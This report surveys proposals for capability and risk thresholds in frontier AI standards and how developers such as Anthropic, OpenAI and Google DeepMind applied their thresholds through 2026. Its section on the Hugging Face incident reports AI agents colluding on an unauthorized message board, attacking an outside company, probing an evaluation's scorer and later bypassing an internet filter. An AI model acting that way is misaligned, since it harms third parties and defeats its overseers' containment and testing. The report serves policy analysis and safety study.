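# Proposals to put capability and risk thresholds into frontier AI standards

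## What is a threshold in an AI standard, and why do people want one?

A threshold in an AI standard is a level, set in advance, that triggers a rule when a model crosses it. It may be an amount of computation, a level of ability (such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen) or a level of risk (such as how likely the model is to contribute to many deaths). Most AI standards have no thresholds. Under them, an organisation must assess its risks, record the results and act on them, but it decides for itself how much risk is too much. Since 2023 developers, governments and researchers have tried to add thresholds for a small class of very capable systems.

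The usual name for that class is frontier AI. In the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the term covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition depends on what the most advanced models can do, a model can drop out of the frontier without changing. Generality matters as much as capability because it makes failures harder to anticipate. The maker of a credit-scoring system knows what it is for and can list the ways it might go wrong, but a frontier model writes software, answers questions about chemistry and carries out long tasks on a computer, so its maker cannot list its possible failures with much confidence.

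Three kinds of document could contain thresholds for such models, and the most formal is the consensus standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes international standards as documents that recognised bodies approve after a consensus-building process and then review every few years. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together through committees of national bodies. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write national standards. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract gives it force. In the EU, this often happens when a standard is cited in the Official Journal, after which products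 made to it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

A code of practice is tied more closely to a particular law than a standard is, and a public authority usually convenes the people who write it. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models. Companies write industry guidance for one another, and no outside body approves it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publishes such guidance. Standards, codes of practice and industry guidance all draw on frontier safety frameworks, which are policies in which individual developers link thresholds to safeguards.

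### Process requirements and performance requirements

A government that wants fewer fires and collisions along its railways could order every railway to inspect the vegetation beside its track each spring, record the findings and have a manager sign the record. This is a process requirement, and the railway complies by taking these steps, whatever the inspectors find. The government could instead order railways to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. This is a performance requirement. The railway chooses how to meet it, and anybody with a tape measure can check the result.

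The three-foot rule is an example from *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), which summarises a workshop of US regulators and scholars. *Performance-Based Regulation* defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the means to the firm. It also gives a looser version of the rule, under which vegetation must not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility. That is a performance standard too, but the inspector has to use judgement, and two inspectors may disagree.

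Process requirements go by several names. *Management-Based Regulation*, an article on rules that require firms to plan and manage their own risks, lists "process-based" and "systems-based" standards among the older terms for much the same idea. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* divides safety rules more simply, into those that require a particular means and those that require someone to achieve or avoid an outcome.

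AI researchers often cite civil aviation's performance requirement that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues convert this to about one such event in 114,155 aircraft operating years. The figure is precise, but nobody can measure it directly. At the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarised, one participant separated standards that rest on measurement, such as a smokestack limit checked by a monitor in the chimney, from standards that rest on prediction, such as a safety level for a nuclear plant that engineers estimate by computer simulation. A limit on the chance that an AI model helps somebody cause a catastrophe also rests on prediction. Participants also noted that if the regulator must approve the simulation, it may end up prescribing the modelling method in detail, which would remove much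 of the freedom that a performance rule offers.

### What the existing AI standards leave open

A company that wants to show it manages AI responsibly would probably start with ISO/IEC 42001, which national bodies voted on as a final draft in late 2023. The standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), covers organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Top management must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and keep improving the management system. The organisation sets its own AI objectives and decides which of the controls in the standard's annex it needs, giving its reasons for including or excluding them. According to its introduction, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes".

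According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, an organisation that seeks certification must assess the likelihood and impact of its AI risks and compare them with risk criteria. But the organisation writes those criteria itself, so two developers could hold the same certificate while one accepts ten times as much risk as the other.

ISO/IEC 23894 covers only risk management, and it offers guidance where 42001 imposes requirements. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard, to AI. CEN adopted it unchanged for Europe in February 2024, and BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024) is the British edition. As Ziosi and colleagues summarise its clause on defining risk criteria, an organisation should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep its measurements consistent and treat several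 risks in combination. These are the right questions for setting a threshold, but each organisation answers them for itself, since the guidance "can be customized to any organization and its context". This is reasonable because the same document has to serve a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a laboratory that trains a frontier model, and no single figure would suit both.

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the European committee declined to develop its risk-management standard for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context. Its 71-page draft, prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The European draft, sampled in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk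 Management*, instead uses the product-safety definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm here means injury to people or interference with their fundamental rights, and the draft expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself.

The draft's clause on risk acceptability criteria requires a provider to have a policy for setting the criteria, a process for establishing and updating them, and a further process for judging all the remaining risks together. The criteria must be objective, and an annex discusses the objective evidence that bears on the choice. However, the scope clause states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The definition of acceptable risk refers to the current values of society, and the provider must work out what those values imply for its product. In the railway example, the railway would now have to set a clearance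 distance and justify it, but would still choose the distance itself.

The text may change after public enquiry, in which any stakeholder from a CEN-CENELEC member country may comment, including people outside the national standards body (ETUC, *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The Finnish standards body took comments from 10 May to 9 July 2026 (SFS, 2026), and the German enquiry period is 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

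Even a final version would fit frontier models only loosely. It is written for AI systems, and a provider sets the criteria according to the system's intended purpose. General-purpose models are designed without a single application, and Ziosi and colleagues consider it uncertain how developers of these models should define scope and context.

### Four jobs for a threshold

People who argue about thresholds often have different kinds in mind, because a threshold can serve at least four purposes, and someone has to set the number for each.

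Lawmakers have themselves set thresholds that decide whom the rules cover. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took a total of more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A model with high-impact capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the figure is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that a training run of that size was then estimated to cost tens of millions of euros.

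Computation is convenient to measure because a developer can forecast it before training begins, and nobody has to design a test of the finished model. But it is a crude proxy for danger, since a better training method produces a more capable model from the same number of operations. EU lawmakers allowed for error in both directions. A provider may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must weigh, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The Commission can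 amend the threshold itself as technology changes. Public authorities therefore control this threshold, but it determines only who must manage risk and sets no limit on how much risk may remain.

Other thresholds determine when a developer tests a model. Examining thoroughly whether a model could help with a biological weapon takes time and specialists, so developers first look for signals that are easier to check. In the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared, Microsoft checks for leading indicators of high-risk capabilities and examines the model more deeply if it finds them, while Anthropic asks whether a model is notably more capable than earlier ones. The UK government's 2023 document also recommends a buffer, a deliberately low threshold that triggers action early so that a model is less likely to pass the main threshold between tests. Developers choose these thresholds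 themselves, and Ziosi and colleagues found that general risk-management standards rarely contain anything like them.

A capability threshold in the narrow sense determines which safeguards a model needs. If the model can do a specified dangerous thing, it must have specified protections, such as stricter access or tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). A developer breaks no rule when its model reaches the threshold. Coglianese and Nash distinguish this use of performance, as a trigger for tiered rules, from performance standards proper. Reaching the threshold may trigger another process ("convene a review") or a requirement that the safeguards achieve a certain result. A standard could therefore contain a dozen capability thresholds without a single performance requirement. Here too, each developer sets its own thresholds,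 and Ziosi and colleagues complain that developers seldom justify their choices in their frameworks. They count Anthropic among the most explicit, because it explains that its levels loosely follow the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

Last, a threshold can set the point at which a developer must stop. In the same comparison, Meta's 2025 framework ties its risk thresholds directly to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. This use is the closest to aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, because the threshold is a limit that the developer may not pass. A mistaken or self-serving choice would also do the most harm here, and the company again makes that choice.

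### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. Days before the summit, it released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* as a companion to those policies. The document's section on "responsible capability scaling" describes a developer that sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

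It also proposed a criterion for good thresholds that is still sound. A company should tie each threshold to concrete, testable results, so that different people who look at the same evidence agree on whether a model has crossed it. The three-foot rule meets this criterion. The government doubted that AI thresholds could fully meet it, given how new the science of evaluation was, and advised developers to weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well as predefined tests. The government required none of this and presented the document as a menu from which companies could choose.

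At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA. Each company agreed to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it had chosen them and to give examples. Each also agreed to proceed only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government announced that the companies would publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Further organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the government's own *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page.

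The wording gives signatories wide discretion. A company may base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment setting, or other factors. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". It may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. The only firm requirement for the thresholds themselves is that it must be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The text sets no common level of intolerable risk, which governments intended to work on separately. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 nations had agreed, for the first time, to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards.

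### The case for common lines

The simplest reason to want shared thresholds is that they would make companies easier to compare. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies define thresholds differently even for the same risk, and that some use one threshold per risk while others use several tiers. Outsiders cannot tell whether two companies' tiers stand for the same combination of probability and severity, so a government comparing two frameworks cannot say which developer is more cautious. Even within one company, it is often unclear whether tiers are equivalent across risks, since the same level may represent quite different amounts of danger for biological weapons and for automated AI research.

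Process standards create a similar difficulty for outside auditors. An auditor can confirm that a developer has risk criteria and applies them, but has little basis for objecting to lax criteria, because the developer has done everything the standard requires. A common threshold would give the auditor something to measure against, provided it met the British government's test of agreement among observers.

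The third argument concerns incentives. A developer that holds back a model until its safeguards are ready bears the cost of the delay, while much of the harm from an early release would fall on other people. The UK government made a similar point in 2023, noting that thresholds often concern the effects a company imposes on society and suggesting that companies publish them and consult outsiders. A developer that sets its own threshold can always relieve commercial pressure by changing it. It loses that option if it shares with all its competitors a threshold that no company can change alone. This argument is reasoning about motives, and its strength depends on how many competitors accept the threshold.

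The main caution, from Coglianese and Nash, is that performance rules work badly unless an authority can specify, measure and monitor the performance it wants. A common number that nobody can measure would give an auditor no more than a process standard does, and it would look more exact than it is. A five-year review cycle may also be too slow for a technology whose leading models change within months. Perhaps for these reasons, Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to have each developer justify its thresholds, state how it treated uncertainty, and tie every tier to a severity and a likelihood. Outsiders could then compare the results, though the standards would not set a common number.

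## What thresholds have developers set, and what happened when models reached them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all revise their thresholds, so it matters which version one reads. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI applied the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, to all of its models discussed below. It began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had reached version 3.0 by December 2025, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quoted it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

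OpenAI tracks three areas and sets two levels in each. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at "Critical" could open unprecedented ones, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and security controls while it develops one. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

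Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause it in one of those ways.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it says the whole industry should do. It declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because its competitors might not follow.

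| Risk | Developer | Threshold | What it triggers | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | (1) Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophe. (2) A stand-in for the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons | (1) Filters on inputs and outputs, access controls, bug bounties, security for the weights. (2) Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses | No probability. Footnotes put the harm in (2) at COVID-19 scale or worse and the pool of specialists at, for example, hundreds |
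| | OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices in making known agents. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel agent, or the model completes the engineering cycle without people | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | None |
| | Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Safety review before release, security for the weights | None |
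| Cyber attack | Anthropic | None in version 3.4 | | |
| | OpenAI | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities. Critical: builds working exploits for many hardened critical systems, or runs novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal, without people | As for biology | None |
| | Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale | As for biology | None |
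| Automated AI research | Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Security research projects, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, outside review | Cost within a factor of 5; twice the rate of progress |
| | OpenAI | High: equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as assistant. Critical: fully automated research | High: security controls. Critical: safeguards during development | Critical: one model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time |
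| | Google DeepMind | AI use substantially speeds up AI progress, or models can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Tighter security, and a safety review that extends to large-scale internal use | None |

Only the rows on automated research contain numbers. For weapons and cyber attacks, the companies use adjectives such as "meaningful", "significant" and "severe", and they measure the help a model gives against different baselines. OpenAI's High biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons takes into account the best models of 2023.

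Anthropic's blank row for cyber attack is odd, given that METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2. Because of the blank, an outsider cannot tell what level of hacking ability would require Anthropic to add a safeguard under this policy. The company may still take precautions against cyber attacks, since it has a separate usage policy.

### Abilities and outcomes

Most of the thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks describe abilities, meaning what somebody could do with the model. A developer can test for these before release by giving the model hard tasks, or by comparing novices who have its help with novices who don't. Google DeepMind's wording combines an ability (help to certain actors) with a result (additional expected harm), though the developer still has to forecast the result.

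Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be reached through either an ability or an outcome. The ability is that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. The outcome is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for an "effective scale-up" of 9 times. Two normal years then give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the pace has doubled if a single year brings a scale-up of about 81 times, rather than 18. Doubling researchers' output would not be enough, since that need not double the pace of progress.

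The doubling must also plausibly be due in large part to automation rather than more staff or computing power. It must hold against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress would have slowed to half its old speed and AI tools only brought it back up to where it was. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but nothing would suggest that runaway progress was about to begin.

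Outcomes, such as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, are harder to dispute than test scores, but developers can measure them only after models have caused them. Anthropic therefore counts a doubling that it observes "or expects", which lets the threshold serve as a warning but makes it depend on the company's own forecast. OpenAI uses both kinds of evidence for its Critical level. The leading indicator is a research agent better than any human scientist, and the lagging indicator is a shorter time to develop a new generation of models.

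### Twelve frameworks compared

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. All except Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set capability thresholds. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer companies make the most demanding commitments. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing; without this, a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard. METR also noted that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

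A count like this includes even vague commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each company on each criterion, 780 pairs in all, they recorded a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

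Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Immature science therefore cannot explain a good part of the shortfall, because some competitor has already made the stronger commitment.

Companies have a better excuse for lacking good numerical thresholds, because nobody in the industry had one to copy. The benchmark scores each company on whether it states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then sets pairs of measurable thresholds, so that if an indicator of risk reaches one level, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach another. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition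 behind them. A company that copied the best of every competitor would score only 39% on the analysis and evaluation criteria, the lowest ceiling of the four groups.

The scores have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues list. They graded written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and two graders might disagree. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, so a low mark partly reflects how far a policy departs from one group's idea of good practice. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%.

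### How one company's thresholds changed

Stelling and colleagues complain that some commitments have weakened over time without clear justification. They add that outsiders cannot tell, without a change log, whether a developer has weakened a commitment or revised it because of something it learned. Anthropic publishes a change log, which makes changes to its policy the easiest to track.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) with matching safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. The October 2024 version replaced tests fixed in advance with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's reason was that its best tests changed too often for the board to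 approve them beforehand. The new version also dropped a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the next threshold, because nobody could predict the buffer with confidence. It downgraded autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) from a threshold to a checkpoint, because Anthropic had decided that this level of ability did not call for stronger safeguards.

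Some changes to developers' policies came from experience. Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from its policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late and evaluations that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing controls for future capability levels because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, which is a drawback of this approach. The change is a retreat from the British government's 2023 test, which relied on agreement among observers.

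### Biology: crossing on suspicion

Anthropic was the first of the three to act on a serious threshold when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. ASL-3 is the level of protection meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed Anthropic to release a model if it showed that the model was far from the threshold, or if it applied the ASL-3 safeguards and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger.

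Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold, and described the step as precautionary. The model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had improved to the point where Anthropic could no longer rule out a crossing, as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards were classifiers (smaller models that screen what users ask and what the model answers), exemptions for vetted users, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the weights. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from a trick that unlocks the model for many users than from theft. That is a fair reason, but the company still loosened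 the requirement just before it had to meet it.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer on the user's behalf, as High in biology and chemistry. It described this also as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. METR quotes an earlier OpenAI assessment that a version of its deep research tool without safeguards was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests, ran automated monitors over its use and suspended offending accounts.

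In both cases, the written threshold is met when a model has a certain ability, but the company acted because it could not show that the model lacked it. For biological weapons, that caution is right, since an unneeded filter does far less harm than a missed danger. However, nobody established whether either model had the ability, so the two cases provide little evidence about whether the threshold is set at the right level.

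By contrast, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed the second biological threshold, for novel weapons, which its system cards (the reports it publishes with each model) call CB-2. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* nevertheless reports that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are consistent because the current text of the threshold requires a model to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and a model can help a strong team a good deal without doing that.

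But this verdict depended on wording that Anthropic had revised on 26 May, two weeks earlier, "to better track the threat model of concern". The equivalent threshold in version 2.2 covered models that could *substantially uplift* the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Under that wording, it would have been much harder to conclude that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. The new threshold may well be better, since it specifies the obstacle that actually holds attackers back.

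### Cyber attack: from High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber attack on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the model's system card, this was again a precaution. OpenAI added automated monitoring and a scheme that gives vetted security professionals fuller access.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments, as well as internal evaluations from the preceding few days that showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in carrying out long programming tasks.

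OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs during development, and its 2025 framework required it to halt further development until it had specified them. A critic warned of this gap at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI therefore developed its response when it already had the model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

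On 1 September OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber level, having previously treated this as only a possibility. Two days later it began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to selected organisations, and planned to widen access later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

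The highest threshold in any of OpenAI's three areas delayed some work by weeks and restricted who could use the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI still released the model, which the framework allows if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

### Automated research: a number that people read differently

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a number in it and ought to be the easiest to apply. It has caused the most trouble.

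In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the older version of this threshold, which was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked, so it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the threshold. Anthropic reworded the replacement in April and again in July, and writes in the change log that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

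From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff. Its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's estimates ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

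The best outside estimate matches the threshold, a doubling, but its range extends well below and well above that. Reasonable people therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the same post, thought it had, based on her colleagues' report and the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more guarded. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

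Readers cannot easily check any of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but defended them, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

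On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned sale of shares, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic explained that the determination reflected its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, and that it had not observed such a speed-up from the models it already had. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts an expected doubling.

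The judgment that the threshold had been met was based on a forecast, and in that sense it came early. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must now get a full outside review of any risk report that covers models that meet the threshold and has significant redactions. It has also planned ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and internal testers who can find ways around its filters better than its bounty hunters do. The policy does not require a pause just because the threshold has been met.

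### Hugging Face: harm during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

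No customer was involved. A threshold that calls for safeguards before release did not apply, because the harm came from the testing that developers use to learn whether a model has reached a threshold. This testing is inherently risky because, to measure how well a model can hack, testers must get it to hack as well as it can. That means giving it tools and often removing the refusals that would protect the public.

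The frameworks differ in how they cover models before release. By METR's count, Amazon, Naver and xAI give conditions for halting a deployment but none for halting development. OpenAI's High level requires security controls during development but leaves the other safeguards until release. Anthropic's policy covers models used only inside the company, but mainly by requiring reports. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that such a model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. That is much longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in three days.

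OpenAI drew a similar lesson. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it linked the incident with the evidence on Astra and promised to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before release to outside users. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment.

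Containment failed again on 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the only decision described here that stopped a planned public release, and it was prompted by the model's behaviour, with no new capability threshold involved.

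A standard that covers testing needs a trigger that developers can check before the test, because the test itself is the dangerous part. The trigger could be the previous model's scores, the computing power used in training, or a forecast with a margin for error. These indicate danger less precisely than a proper evaluation, so some developers would build expensive containment for models that turn out to be harmless. After July 2026, that expense seems justified, at least for tests of hacking ability.

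## Should the line be drawn at a level of risk or at a level of capability?

None of the developers' thresholds for weapons or cyber attacks includes a probability of harm that the developer would accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) asks whether developers should state one, and how much should depend on it.

### The argument for using both

Koessler and her co-authors start from the purpose of a threshold, which is to limit the harm a model may cause. Deciding how much harm is too much means choosing a probability and a severity, and a risk threshold states that choice directly. One of their examples caps the increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage. Anyone who finds the cap too loose can propose a tighter one in the same units.

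Whether a model that crosses a capability threshold causes harm depends on other factors too. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen leads to a catastrophe only if some novice wants to make one, gets the materials, gets past the safeguards and escapes notice. If the number of terrorists grows, the same capability carries more risk, but the threshold stays the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) criticizes the industry's current capability thresholds for mainly capturing the possibility of harm and often neglecting outside factors such as who the attackers are. Developers then struggle to justify how strong a safeguard should be, because they have not tied it to any concrete accident. Some harms, such as those to fundamental rights, may not show up in tests of a model's performance.

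Risk thresholds are hard to apply because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A developer can test a model's capability by giving it a hundred hard virology tasks and counting the successes, but it can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened in a comparable way. It has to ask experts how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how much the model would help them, and two competent teams could easily reach answers that differ tenfold. A company eager to release a model could then pick a defensible estimate just below the limit. Capability tests leave less room for this, but they don't eliminate it, as shown by the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research.

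Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct part if risk estimates become more reliable. They also regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the risk thresholds.

If a risk estimate is too unreliable to decide a release, it is also too unreliable for the middle step of working out which capability corresponds to a tolerable risk. The same guesswork enters earlier and is harder to see by the time anyone runs a test. The recommendation still improves on current practice, because a developer that works from a risk threshold makes its estimate well before launch and can publish it for others to criticize. Developers that start with a capability threshold make the same guess about risk without writing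 it down.

### What a risk threshold can look like

A risk threshold can limit the chance of one kind of event or the expected harm summed over many possible events. Either limit can apply to the total risk or only to the increase over a baseline. The figures in this table are invented to show the four combinations.

| | Limit on the total | Limit on the increase |
|---|---|---|
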